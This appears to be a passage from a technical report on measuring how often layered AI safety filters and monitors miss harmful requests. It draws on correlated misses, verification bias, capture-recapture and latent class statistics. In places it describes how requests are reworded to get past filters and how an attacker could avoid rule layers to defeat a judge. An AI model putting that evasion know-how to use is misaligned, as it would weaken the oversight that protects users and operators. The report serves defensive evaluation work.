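Karne also paired the filters under the any-flag rule, which blocks a request if either filter flags it. The test used 344 requests that the model refused in one wording but answered in another, and counted how many got past the filters in the wording the model answered. The best single filter, gpt-oss-safeguard, let through 153. Adding WildGuard cut this to 108 but raised the false-alarm rate from 1% to 1.8%, and at that rate gpt-oss-safeguard alone let through only 116. To keep the pair's false alarms at 1%, Karne had to make both filters flag fewer requests, and the pair then let through 163. None of the 21 possible pairs beat the best single filter at a 1% false-alarm rate under this rule. Averaging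 the two filters' scores instead beat it for one pair, which let through 133.

The shared false-alarm budget explains most of this disappointing result, and correlation explains only a small part. If gpt-oss-safeguard and WildGuard had missed requests independently at the stricter thresholds, they would still have let through about 149, hardly fewer than the 153 for one filter.

Fifteen of the 21 pairs had more shared misses than independence predicts, mostly by small margins. WildGuard and Qwen3Guard had the largest gap, with 203 requests missed by both and 180 predicted. Only four of the fifteen pairs had a prediction outside the 95% confidence interval for the number of shared misses.

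A small margin can still mean heavy overlap, because filters that miss most of the requests have little room to overlap more than independent filters would. A pair cannot miss more requests than its better filter misses alone. WildGuard let through 177 requests at a false-alarm rate of 1% and 221 at 0.5%, and its threshold in the pair must lie between those two settings. The pair could therefore have let through at most 221 requests. It let through 203, which is more than halfway from the number expected under independence to complete overlap.

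### Testing filters one at a time

Testing every safeguard separately may not predict how they behave together. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around an open-weight model, first one at a time and then all together. In the separate tests, at least one safeguard led to a refusal on 60 of 100 harmless prompts. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had caused the model to refuse on its own.

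Misses showed a similar gap. In the separate tests, 47% of harmful tasks got past all six safeguards, compared with 57% when the six ran together. Adding the seventh, a strong classifier, brought both figures down to about 2%, which left too few misses for a useful comparison.

The calculation is invalid for two reasons. First, two of the safeguards change what the model reads or how it produces its answer, so later safeguards in the assembled system check different material than they did in the separate tests. Second, a blocking chain's miss rate depends on whether its safeguards miss the same input, but the separate tests used different inputs for the same task, so they show only whether two safeguards fail on the same tasks.

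Filters that only read and flag items avoid the first problem, and having them all score the same items, as Yang did, avoids the second.

### Shared difficulty or a shared mechanism?

Filters may miss the same items because those items are hard for any filter, which is enough to produce correlation, as Eckhardt and Lee showed for software. Or they may share a mechanism, such as relying on the same cues because they learned from similar data. The difference matters to a team choosing its next filter, because a different kind of filter could catch items missed through a shared mechanism but would do little for items that are hard for any filter.

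Yang tried to separate the two by giving each action a difficulty score. For any pair of judges, the score is the share of the *other* filters that missed the action. If difficulty were the whole explanation and the score measured it well, the two judges would miss independently among actions with the same score. Difficulty explains the share of the excess joint misses that disappears after grouping actions by score.

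The share of the excess that Yang attributed to difficulty depended heavily on the method. When the other two judges were used to measure difficulty, the share was 53.9% if review counted as a catch and 61.8% if it counted as a miss. Adding the rule layer to the difficulty score lowered these figures to 31.8% and 48.1%. The rule layer's misses are a poor guide to which actions are hard for a language model, so including them makes the score less informative.

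Even the version without the rules can understate or overstate the effect of difficulty. With two other judges, the score has only three possible values, so it cannot separate fairly hard actions from very hard ones and leaves out some of the effect of difficulty. But if all four judges have the same blind spot, the other two will also miss the actions in it, which makes a shared mechanism look like difficulty. Yang concludes that the data cannot determine the share, and that the part left over is not evidence of a shared mechanism.

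Other studies used other measures of difficulty and got a still wider range:

| Study | Measure of difficulty | Share attributed to difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yang | Misses by the other two judges | 54–62% |
| Yang | The same, plus misses by the rules | 32–48% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, first model | How often a task succeeds with no safeguards | 71% |
| Alotaibi and Ahmed, a model that refuses more | The same | 34% |
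| Kohli | Disagreement among 100 human annotators | 7–14% |
| Hossain and colleagues, strong judges | Errors by weaker judges | None on general answers, about 10% on safety-related ones |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because Yang's is a share of excess joint misses, Kohli's is a share of the accuracy the panel loses to correlation, and the others are shares of the correlation itself. Still, the low figures at the bottom suggest that strong language models share errors on items that people and weaker models don't find especially hard.

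Karne's experiments are the most direct evidence for a shared mechanism. They indicate that the model and the filters all respond to the wording of a request as well as its content. In one test, Karne shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction associated with a change of wording, without changing the text. The filter's flag rate on requests that the model answers rose from 26% to 100%, while random shifts of the same size had almost no effect. In another test, Karne retrained the filter on requests in several wordings. Its recall on new requests that the model answers rose from 24% to 89%, at the same 1% false-alarm rate on ordinary prompts. Retraining made most of those requests easy to catch, so they can't have been hard for every possible filter. However, it also raised the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts that contain alarming words from 0.4% to 9.4%.

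The choice between the two explanations is partly a matter of definition. Eckhardt and Lee define difficulty for one development process at a time, so a blind spot shared by all language models counts as difficulty, but only for language models.

Yang's results are mixed on whether items that are hard for one kind of filter are also hard for another. The rules caught 52 of the 59 actions that Opus missed, or 88%, about the same as their catch rate over all 560, so the actions Opus missed were not noticeably harder for the rules. But Yang also ran the rules and the three Claude models on 558 risky code snippets from another research team, and on the stricter count every filter missed more than half of them. On these snippets, the rules paired with a Claude model scored about midway between independence and complete overlap. When review counted as a catch, difficulty accounted for 76% to 91%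 of these pairs' excess joint misses. The independence seen on Yang's own test sets therefore may not hold elsewhere.

### From test sets to live traffic

These studies are good reason not to multiply the miss rates of language-model filters. The judges' misses were correlated on average in each of Yang's three sets and on the outside set, and they stayed correlated when Yang repeated the work with other model versions. But none of the studies measured overlap on a random sample of a service's harmful traffic, and their numbers are unlikely to apply to that traffic.

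The main obstacle is that test sets don't reproduce the mix of easy and hard items that a service receives. The people who build them may also leave out unclear cases. When Yang's team prepared the set on which the rules did badly, they dropped 31 of 224 actions because a human annotator disagreed with the original label.

Both φ and the error from multiplying miss rates depend on the mix of harmful items as well as on the filters. In the running example, a fifth of harmful items are hard to detect, φ is 0.28, and multiplication understates the joint miss rate by a factor of 3.6. With the same filters but only one in fifty items hard to detect, φ would fall to 0.12, but multiplication would understate the joint miss rate by a factor of 5.

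A filter's miss rate also depends on the harmless traffic used to set its threshold. When Karne applied the original thresholds to a second collection of ordinary prompts, the filters flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of them instead of 1%. After Karne reset the thresholds to flag 1% of the new collection, WildGuard missed 258 of the 344 test requests, up from 177.

The filters also change. In Yang's main test, Sonnet missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, but an earlier version of the same model missed only 21 when Yang tested it separately. The provider substituted an older version of Opus in 50 of 112 batches of requests, and in 36 of those the only sign was a field in Yang's log. The split between judges and rules was much more stable across these changes than the individual miss rates were.

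An attacker could undo even that split by learning what the rules match, avoiding it, and then concentrating on the judge. Yang's test actions did not adapt to the filters, and a φ near zero on a fixed test set does not show that the filters would withstand such an attacker.

Finally, joint misses are so rare in these data that their rates are uncertain even for the test sets. The rules and Opus jointly missed 7 of 560 actions, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 2.6%. Only two actions got past all five of Yang's filters, so the miss rate of the full stack could be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.3%.

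## What can be learned when only flagged inputs are labelled?

When only flagged items are labelled, analysts can tell which of two filters catches more harmful items and how many extra ones a second filter catches, but not how many harmful items get past all the filters. They can estimate that number from the overlap between the filters' catches, but only by assuming how the misses are related. Analysts usually assume the misses are independent, which makes the estimate too low when they are positively correlated.

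### Why measured sensitivity is too high

In the running example, two filters score 1,000,000 items, of which 10,000 are harmful. Suppose reviewers label every item that at least one filter flags, and nothing else.

| Filter A | Filter B | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Flags | 8,356 | 0 | 8,356 |
| Flags | Passes | 644 | 0 | 644 |
| Passes | Flags | 644 | 0 | 644 |
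| Passes | Passes | unknown | unknown | 990,356 |

The operator knows that the bottom row totals 990,356 items, so the only missing number is how many of them are harmful (the true number is 356).

An analyst who leaves out the unlabelled items will overestimate sensitivity. Reviewers found 9,644 harmful items, of which filter A caught 9,000, so its sensitivity appears to be 93.3% instead of the true 90%. The pair appears to catch everything, because reviewers never see the harmful items that both filters missed. A filter used alone would appear perfect for the same reason, however poor it was. Medical researchers call this verification bias.

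Some useful quantities are free of this bias. As *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the choice of whom to check depends only on the test result. The ratio of two sensitivities is also unaffected, according to *Comparing dichotomous screening tests*. Each sensitivity is the number of harmful items caught divided by the same unknown total, which cancels out of the ratio. Here each filter caught 9,000 harmful items, so they are equally sensitive. The operator also knows that filter B caught 644 harmful items that A missed, which may be enough to decide whether B is worth running.

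### Correcting for the unlabelled items

If reviewers also label some of the items that a filter passed, an analyst can use a correction by Begg and Greenes. It applies the rate of harm among labelled items to the unlabelled items with the same verdict:

estimated catches = all flagged items × share harmful among labelled flagged items

estimated misses = all passed items × share harmful among labelled passed items

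corrected sensitivity = estimated catches ÷ (estimated catches + estimated misses)

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example of 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 patients with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy and 50 of those have cancer. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy and 5 of those have cancer. The biopsies alone suggest a sensitivity of 50/55, or 91%. Scaling the biopsy results up to all the patients in each group gives about 67 cancers among the abnormal scans and 50 among the normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%. In real data from *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure*, the correction lowered the estimated sensitivity of a needle test for breast cancer from 97% to 86%.

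The correction assumes that labels are *missing at random*, which here means that among items with the same verdict, the choice of which to label does not depend on whether they are harmful. This would often be false for an AI service. If reviewers read a passed item because someone reported it or because the account looked suspicious, the item is probably more likely to be harmful than other passed items, and the correction will overestimate the misses. Analysts can adjust only for the reasons for review that the service recorded.

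Even when the assumption holds, the result can depend on a few labels. If the 40 biopsies in Cronin and Vickers' example had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 77%. One cancer would make it 87%, and none 100%. The problem is worse for filters because misses are rare. The single filter in the report's first table has a true sensitivity of 90%. It passed 98,911 items, 10 of them harmful. If reviewers labelled 1,000 of the passed items at random, there is a 90% chance that they would find nothing harmful, and the correction would then put the filter's sensitivity at 100%. If they found one harmful item, the estimate would be 48%.

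If nobody labels any passed items, the correction fails because the harmful share of labelled passed items is zero divided by zero. In the scan example, anywhere from none to all of the 400 patients with normal scans could then have cancer, so the sensitivity could be anything from 14% to 100%. Newer corrections, such as the one in *Partial verification bias correction using scaled inverse probability resampling* (Arifin and Yusof, 2025), also assume that labels are missing at random. Reweighting the labelled items can't help if none of them are passed items.

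### Verdicts that early stopping hides

The table for the two filters assumes that both score every item, but in most layered systems they don't. In a blocking chain, filter B never scores the items A flagged. The operator knows that A caught 9,000 harmful items but not how many of them B would also have caught, so the top two rows of the table merge. In a cascade, B never scores the items A passed, so the bottom two rows merge.

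Early stopping also changes the later filter's measured catch rate. Filter B catches 90% of all harmful items. Placed second in a chain, it receives only the 1,000 harmful items that A missed and catches 644 of them, or 64%. Placed second in a cascade, it receives the 9,000 that A flagged and catches 93%. Both figures are correct for the items that reach B, but neither is its sensitivity on all harmful traffic, and the figure may change if an operator moves B to another position.

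In a real chain the operator couldn't calculate the 64%, because it depends on the 356 items that both filters missed. Ringham, Alonzo and colleagues (2010), in *Estimates of sensitivity and specificity can be biased*, worked through this problem for a trial in which women have an MRI scan after a normal mammogram. In their example, MRI detects 86% of all breast cancers but, under their assumptions, only 71% of those that mammography misses. The trial's estimate would be about 96% instead of 71%, because only a tenth of the cancers that both tests miss are discovered, and the women with the undiscovered cancers are counted as healthy.

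In shadow running, B scores every item for measurement, so the operator gets the missing verdicts and can separate the merged rows. In a cascade, reviewers must also label the items that only B flags, which the system would otherwise let through unread.

Some verdicts are hard to recover even this way. If an input filter blocks a request before the model answers, an output filter has nothing to score unless the operator generates the answer in isolation. If a monitor stops an agent, nobody can observe what the agent would have done next.

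Shadow running also leaves the bottom row unlabelled. Adding filters makes that row smaller, but agreement among them is weak evidence that it is clean. In *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, Gun (2026) had four language models search companies' annual reports for numerical limits that lenders impose on borrowers. Two other models then read a sample of the reports in full. Gun estimates that all four models missed the limit in about one in eight of the reports that stated one. People reviewing only the reports on which the models disagreed would not have seen these.

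### Estimating misses from overlap

*Capture-recapture* estimates the missing number without labels on passed items. Ecologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, mark and release them, and later count how many marked animals are in a second catch. If the second catch includes half of the marked animals, it probably includes about half of the unmarked ones too. Walter's *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* considers the corresponding problem for two medical tests when doctors confirm only positive results.

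For filters, the marked animals are the harmful items that A flagged. Among these, B's misses and catches are in the ratio "only A" to "both". If the filters miss items independently, the same ratio holds among the items that A missed. B caught "only B" of those, so:

items missed by both = (only A × only B) ÷ both

In the running example, this gives 644 × 644 ÷ 8,356, or about 50, while the true number is 356. The estimated system miss rate is 0.5%, but the true rate is 3.56%. Multiplying the filters' true miss rates would give 1%. The estimate is even lower because the method also overestimates each filter's sensitivity, at 92.8% instead of 90%.

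A standard 95% confidence interval for the number of missed items runs from about 35 to 65. It is narrow because the counts are large, and it accounts only for chance variation in them, not for error from a false assumption. More traffic would narrow the interval further without correcting the wrong estimate.

Positive correlation always pushes the estimate down. The odds ratio between the two filters' verdicts on harmful items is:

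odds ratio = (both × neither) ÷ (only A × only B)

Rearranging this shows that the true number missed by both is the capture-recapture estimate multiplied by the odds ratio. Positive correlation means an odds ratio above 1. In the running example it is 7.2, so the estimate is too low by a factor of 7.2. The items A catches are mostly easy, so B's catch rate on them is a poor guide to its catch rate on the items A misses.

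Capture-recapture can be checked on real filters using Yang's test set, because the number of joint misses is known. Claude Haiku and Claude Opus both caught 471 of the 560 harmful actions, and each caught 30 that the other missed. From these counts, the method would estimate about 2 joint misses, but there were 29. For Opus and the text-pattern rules, whose misses were nearly uncorrelated, it would estimate about 8, and there were 7. The method works on the pair whose misses look independent, but an operator without labels on the joint misses couldn't tell which pair that was.

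Even an underestimate may be better than no estimate. *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology* found that most of the estimators it tested were less biased than a count of the unique cases found. Using that count as the total amounts to assuming that no cases were missed.

With a third filter, the analyst can use a more flexible model in which every pair may be correlated, but must assume that the odds ratio between A and B is the same among the harmful items C caught and those it missed. For three filters like those in the running example, this model estimates that all three missed about 855 items, when the true number is 148. The estimate is too high because the odds ratio is 8.6 among the items C caught but only 1.5 among those it missed, most of which are hard and so vary less in difficulty. A model that allows for correlation can therefore overestimate the misses by nearly as large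 a factor as assuming independence underestimates them with two filters.

### Borrowing the association from harmless items

Operators usually have plenty of labelled false alarms, which show how the filters' verdicts are related on harmless items. Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, proposed two estimators that assume the relation is the same for harmful items. They differ in what they hold equal:

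- *Homogeneous dependence* compares how often both filters flag an item with how often they would if they were independent, and assumes that this ratio is equal in the two groups.
- *Homogeneous odds ratio* assumes that the odds ratio is equal in the two groups.

Either assumption gives the one equation needed to split the bottom row into harmful and harmless items. If the odds ratios are equal, the analyst uses capture-recapture to estimate how many harmful items both filters passed, does the same for harmless items, and then divides the actual number that both passed in proportion to the two estimates.

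Böhning and Patilea tested their estimators on several medical screening studies in which everyone's disease status was known, and found that they did better than the earlier methods. But safety filters catch most of a rare class and seldom flag the common one, and the assumptions can go badly wrong under those conditions. Suppose each filter in the running example also flags 1% of the harmless items. The estimated number of harmful items missed by both, which is really 356, then depends heavily on how correlated the false alarms are:

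| φ among harmless items | Estimate with homogeneous dependence | Estimate with homogeneous odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 53 | 50 |
| 0.05 | about 45,000 | about 330 |
| 0.4 | about 275,000 | about 5,600 |

Homogeneous dependence fails because the ratio of how often two filters flag an item together to how often independence predicts they would is tightly limited among harmful items. A filter that catches 90% of harmful items can't catch more than 100% of the ones another filter catches, so the ratio is at most 1/0.9, or 1.11. The ratio can be far higher for false alarms because they are rare. With a φ of 0.4, the filters raise false alarms together about 41 times as often as independence predicts. The two ratios can be equal only if the filters miss almost all harmful items, so that is what the method estimates.

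The odds ratio has no such ceiling, and the estimate happens to be close when φ is 0.05. But the two odds ratios need not match. Filters tend to miss harmful items because something disguises the harm, and to flag harmless items because something in them looks alarming. There is no obvious reason why these causes would produce equally strong associations.

The repeated bowel test described by Fanshawe and colleagues allows a small check on real data. The correlation between the two results was 0.667 among the ten patients with cancer and 0.479 among the others. This difference is enough that homogeneous dependence would imply about 41 cancers missed by both tests, when there was one. A homogeneous odds ratio would imply none, because the second test found no cancer that the first had missed. Ten cancers are too few to reject equal odds ratios, but they show how unstable the estimate is. Yang's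 data can't settle the question for AI filters either. Haiku raised 18 false alarms on 379 harmless actions and Opus raised 16, so independence would predict fewer than one in common, and any odds ratio from such small numbers would be very uncertain.

An analyst also cannot choose between the assumptions by seeing which fits the data best. Li, Chu and Nie consider several versions of the idea in *A two-stage estimation for screening studies using two diagnostic tests*. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2014) point out in *A two-stage Bayesian method for estimating accuracy and disease prevalence* that the five models in that earlier paper give different estimates but fit the data equally well.

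Liu and colleagues instead start with a plausible range for each test's sensitivity and update it with the data. They applied this to 5,727 people who took two bowel tests. At least one test was positive for 367 of them, of whom 29 had cancer or a large precancerous growth. Nobody checked whether the other 5,360 had either condition. The estimated sensitivity of the two tests combined was 40% with pessimistic starting ranges and 95% with optimistic ones. With a starting range of 0 to 100% for each test, the 95% interval for the combined sensitivity ran from 3% to 99%, so the data barely narrowed the range.

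### Capture-recapture on AI logs and judges

*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) is the most careful recent test of capture-recapture in AI. Theodoro replayed recorded sessions of AI agents while repeatedly cutting off the software that collects their logs. Two logs recorded actions as they happened, and a third source showed which actions had left a trace in the final state of the system. A separate ledger gave the true count. An action that no log recorded corresponds to a harmful item that no filter flags.

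In the main experiment, the 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs, or 269 of 300 if another 23 runs with technical faults are counted as failures. Even under favourable conditions, the uncertainty was larger than the quantity of interest. The intervals had a median width of 32 actions, but on average only about 23 actions per run were missing from every source.

When Theodoro used only the two logs, which lost records in the same outages, the interval contained the true value in 10 of the 277 runs. Two similar language-model judges present much the same problem because they can miss the same inputs.

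Theodoro lists six conditions for relying on the method. They apply to logs, but each has a rough counterpart for filters:

| Condition for logs | Counterpart for filters |
| --- | --- |
| No available counter numbers every action | Nobody can label all the traffic |
| Auditors can match records of the same action exactly | Every filter's log identifies the item it scored |
| At least two logs itemise every route an action can take, and none loses a whole batch at once | At least two filters can read every kind of content, and none fails on a whole batch at once |
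| One source is of a different kind | Text rules run beside language-model judges, for example |
| That source sees what the others lose together as well as it sees everything else | The rules catch the items that the judges miss as often as they catch other harmful items |
| The interval allows for losses that come in blocks | The interval allows for attackers who reuse one disguise many times |

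Gun's study shows how the third condition can fail. All 16 missed reports in the sample traced back to rules the four models shared. In five of these reports, the software had not selected the relevant clause for the models to read, so comparing their answers could not have revealed it. Safety filters that share a preprocessing step, such as truncating long inputs, could have the same problem.

The fifth condition is probably the hardest for filters to meet, because an item that defeats the judges may be harder for the rules as well. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the logs lost records 20% more often for actions that the final state couldn't reveal. The share of intervals containing the true value fell to 19%, but the intervals were barely wider than before. Theodoro concludes that an auditor can't check the six conditions from the estimate and has to establish them by examining how the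 system works.

There is less evidence on AI judges. Theodoro reports that a 2026 project by Parit Kansal used capture-recapture with language-model judges to estimate the number of labelling errors, and that its intervals were valid but too wide to improve on a raw count.

An operator can guarantee independence by replacing one of the filters with a random sample of traffic that reviewers label. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses such a sample, called an anchor stream, to count cases of disease.

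## How can misses be estimated with no labels, and when is the answer unique?

A latent class model can estimate miss rates without any labels, whereas capture-recapture needs reviewers to label every item that a filter flags. If three filters err independently on harmful items, and also on harmless ones, the frequencies of their combined verdicts are enough to determine each filter's miss rate. Two filters are enough if both run on two kinds of traffic with different shares of harmful items. Even when only one answer is possible, estimating it with useful precision can take a huge amount of traffic if harmful items are rare.

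### The two-class model

A latent class is a group that nobody observes directly. Here there are two, the harmful items and the harmless ones. Let π be the prevalence, and let Se₁ and Sp₁ be the sensitivity and specificity of filter 1, and so on. Three filters can produce eight patterns of verdicts, from three flags to three passes. Any pattern can come from a harmful item or a harmless one, so its probability is a sum of two terms. For items that filters 1 and 2 flag and filter 3 passes, it is:

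probability = π × Se₁ × Se₂ × (1 − Se₃) + (1 − π) × (1 − Sp₁) × (1 − Sp₂) × Sp₃

The first term covers harmful items that the first two filters catch and the third misses. The second covers harmless items on which the first two raise false alarms and the third does not. Multiplying within each term is valid only if the filters are conditionally independent in both classes. The other seven patterns have equations of the same form. The analyst takes the left-hand sides from the service's logs and looks for the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that reproduce them.

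The model assumes that filters miss items independently, so its system miss rate for a blocking chain is always the product of the filters' separate miss rates. The model can replace the labels, but it can't detect whether filters tend to miss the same items.

The method comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the true answers. In one example, five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, solved the case of two tests and two groups of people. AI researchers now commonly use Dawid and Skene's method to combine the verdicts of language-model judges. However, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation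 for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, warn that these judges often violate the method's independence assumption.

### Solving for three filters

Suppose three filters score 10,000 items from accounts that a service already finds suspicious, and 2,000 of the items are harmful. The filters catch 90%, 80% and 70% of the harmful items, and each raises a false alarm on 10% of the harmless ones. Their errors are independent within each class. The analyst sees only the last column of this table:

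| Filter 1 | Filter 2 | Filter 3 | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flags | Flags | Flags | 1,008 | 8 | 1,016 |
| Flags | Flags | Passes | 432 | 72 | 504 |
| Flags | Passes | Flags | 252 | 72 | 324 |
| Passes | Flags | Flags | 112 | 72 | 184 |
| Flags | Passes | Passes | 108 | 648 | 756 |
| Passes | Flags | Passes | 48 | 648 | 696 |
| Passes | Passes | Flags | 28 | 648 | 676 |
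| Passes | Passes | Passes | 12 | 5,832 | 5,844 |

Although the filters are independent within each class, their verdicts are correlated across all traffic because all of them tend to flag harmful items. Pepe and Janes (2005) showed in *Insights into Latent Class Analysis* how to calculate the error rates from these correlations using ordinary algebra.

The solution is easiest to follow with one number for each filter:

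D = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A filter's D is its flag rate on harmful items minus its flag rate on harmless ones. D is 1 for a perfect filter and 0 for one that flags at random. Here the three filters have D values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, which the analyst doesn't yet know.

On harmful items, filter i's flag rate is above its overall average by (1 − π)Dᵢ. On harmless items it is below the average by πDᵢ. Within a class the filters are independent, so to find the average product of two filters' deviations we can multiply these gaps. Weighting the two classes by their sizes gives the covariance over all traffic:

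covᵢⱼ = π(1 − π)²DᵢDⱼ + (1 − π)π²DᵢDⱼ = π(1 − π)DᵢDⱼ

Multiplying three deviations instead of two gives the three-way central moment, T. The harmless term is now negative, because it contains three negative gaps:

T = π(1 − π)³D₁D₂D₃ − (1 − π)π³D₁D₂D₃ = π(1 − π)(1 − 2π)D₁D₂D₃

The analyst can calculate the left-hand sides from the table's last column. Filter 1 flags 26% of all items, filter 2 flags 24%, and their flags overlap on 15.2%, so cov₁₂ = 0.152 − 0.26 × 0.24 = 0.0896. Similarly, cov₁₃ is 0.0768, cov₂₃ is 0.0672 and T is 0.032256.

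Dividing T by the square root of the product of the covariances cancels all the D values, leaving an equation with only the prevalence in it:

V = T ÷ √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ × cov₂₃) = (1 − 2π) ÷ √(π(1 − π))

π = ½ ± √(¼ − 1 ÷ (4 + V²))

In the example V is 1.5, so the prevalence is either 20% or 80%. The analyst picks 20%, for reasons explained below. Pepe and Janes were puzzled that the prevalence depends only on V and not on how often each test is positive. One explanation is that (1 − 2π) ÷ √(π(1 − π)) is the skewness, or lopsidedness, of a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" with probability π, so V measures the skewness of the hidden label.

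The covariances then give each filter's D:

D₁ = √(cov₁₂ × cov₁₃ ÷ cov₂₃) ÷ √(π(1 − π)) = 0.32 ÷ 0.4 = 0.8

Filter 1's overall flag rate equals its false-alarm rate plus πD₁, so its false-alarm rate is 0.26 − 0.16, or 10%. Adding D₁ gives a sensitivity of 90%. The same steps give sensitivities of 80% and 70% for the other two filters. The system miss rate of a blocking chain is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.6%, which matches the 12 harmful items in the bottom row.

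Under the formula for D₁, a filter gets a high accuracy estimate if its agreement with the other two is strong relative to their agreement with each other. The model attributes all agreement to the filters' ability to recognise harm, so a flaw that two filters share can make both look more accurate.

### Fitting by expectation-maximisation

With more than three filters, a single set of error rates usually can't reproduce every observed frequency exactly. The analyst instead looks for the values that make the observed verdicts most probable, which statisticians call maximum likelihood estimates. Dawid and Skene found them with the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between guessing the labels and recalculating the error rates:

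1. Choose starting values. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, start from the majority opinion. Their first guess at the prevalence is the share of cases with at least two positive verdicts out of three, and their first guess at a reader's false-alarm rate is how often that reader says yes when the other two say no. A filter's sensitivity can start as the share of items it flags among those that the other two flag.
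2. In the expectation step, use the current values to calculate the probability that an item with each pattern of verdicts is harmful. Divide the items with that pattern between the two classes accordingly.
3. In the maximisation step, treat the divided counts as if they came from real labels, and recalculate the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values stop changing.

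In the example, the majority vote gives a starting prevalence of 20.3% and a starting sensitivity of 84.7% for filter 1. Given all the starting values, an item that only filter 1 flags has a 15.8% chance of being harmful, so the algorithm counts about 120 of the 756 such items as harmful. After it divides the items in all eight patterns this way, its estimate of filter 1's sensitivity rises to 86.9%, and further rounds bring it to 90%. The estimated number of harmful items that all three filters missed falls from 26 in the first round to the correct 12.

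Dawid and Skene call the algorithm "slow but sure". It can still stop at a solution that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall, so analysts often run it from several starting points.

### Two filters and two kinds of traffic

With only two filters there is no three-way moment. Hui and Walter's solution is to run the same two tests on two populations. Their method needs three assumptions:

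- The prevalence differs between the populations.
- Each test has the same sensitivity and specificity in both.
- The tests' errors are independent within each class.

Suppose filters 1 and 2 from the example also score 10,000 items from new accounts, of which 10% are harmful:

| Verdicts | Suspicious accounts | New accounts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both flag | 1,520 | 810 |
| Only filter 1 flags | 1,080 | 990 |
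| Only filter 2 flags | 880 | 890 |
| Neither flags | 6,520 | 7,310 |

Filter 1 flags 26% of the first group and 18% of the second, a difference of 0.08. For filter 2, the difference is 0.07. If each filter is equally accurate in both groups, these differences can only come from a difference in prevalence. If d is that unknown difference, then dD₁ = 0.08 and dD₂ = 0.07.

The covariance between the two filters is 0.0896 in the first group and 0.0504 in the second. Dividing each by 0.08 × 0.07 cancels D₁ and D₂ and gives two ratios, r₁ = 16 and r₂ = 9. Each equals π(1 − π) ÷ d² for its own group, which leaves two equations for the two prevalences. Solving them gives:

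d = 1 ÷ √((r₁ − r₂)² + 2(r₁ + r₂) + 1) = 1 ÷ √100 = 0.1

sum of the two prevalences = 1 − (r₁ − r₂) × d = 0.3

The prevalences are therefore 20% and 10%, and D₁ and D₂ are 0.8 and 0.7, as they should be.

Hui and Walter applied their method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium study. They estimated prevalences of 2.7% and 71.7%, and miss rates of 3.4% and 3.1% for the two tests. Among 362 patients with culture-confirmed tuberculosis, the tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%. The agreement is encouraging, but these patients came from the same sanatorium study that supplied the second population. The case was also easy because the prevalences were so far apart that a simpler method, which treats one test as perfect, gave nearly the same answers for the other. An AI service is unlikely to have a stream of traffic in which most items are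 harmful.

The two populations for an AI service might be new and long-standing accounts, or requests from a consumer app and from outside developers' software. Slote and Lee (2024) adapted the design to machine-learning classifiers in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, and suggest using data from different data centres or regions.

It would be hard to find populations that differ in prevalence but not in the filters' accuracy. Determined attackers are probably more common among suspicious accounts, and they disguise their requests better, so the filters would miss a larger share of the harmful requests there. Outside developers may include more security researchers, whose harmless requests look alarming. Veterinary researchers have the same difficulty. *Latent class evaluation of the performance of serological tests*, a study of brucellosis in Tanzanian livestock, points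 out that the prevalence of other infections that trigger false positives may also vary between groups of animals. For AI judges, *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that error rates measured on one agent's behaviour can't in general be applied to another's.

The two-population design is the three-filter design with a crude third filter that flags everything from a suspicious account and passes everything from a new one. The other two filters are equally accurate in both populations only if, within each class, their errors are unrelated to the third filter's verdict. Harm is more common in one population than the other only if that verdict carries some information about harm.

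This equivalence is a problem for Slote and Lee's suggestion that services with a single population split their traffic in two by statistical clustering. The clusters would have to differ in their share of harm but have no other relation to the filters' errors. That seems unlikely if the clustering and the filters use the same features of the input.

### Counting equations and unknowns

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would fix it at a single value. As a first check, an analyst can compare the number of unknowns in a model with the number of free proportions in the data. With k filters there are 2ᵏ possible patterns of verdicts, whose proportions must add up to 1, so 2ᵏ − 1 of them are free. The independence model has 2k + 1 unknowns: a sensitivity and a specificity for each filter, plus the prevalence. Allowing a covariance between every pair of filters, separately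 for harmful and harmless items, adds two unknowns per pair.

| Filters | Free proportions | Unknowns if errors are independent | Unknowns with every pairwise covariance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 31 | 11 | 31 |

Two filters on one population give three proportions, but there are five unknowns. More traffic makes those proportions more precise but doesn't add a fourth. Dendukuri, Bélisle and Joseph (2010), in *Bayesian sample size for diagnostic test studies*, recall earlier findings that even an infinite sample is sometimes not enough. A second population adds three proportions and only one unknown, its prevalence, so there are then six proportions and six unknowns.

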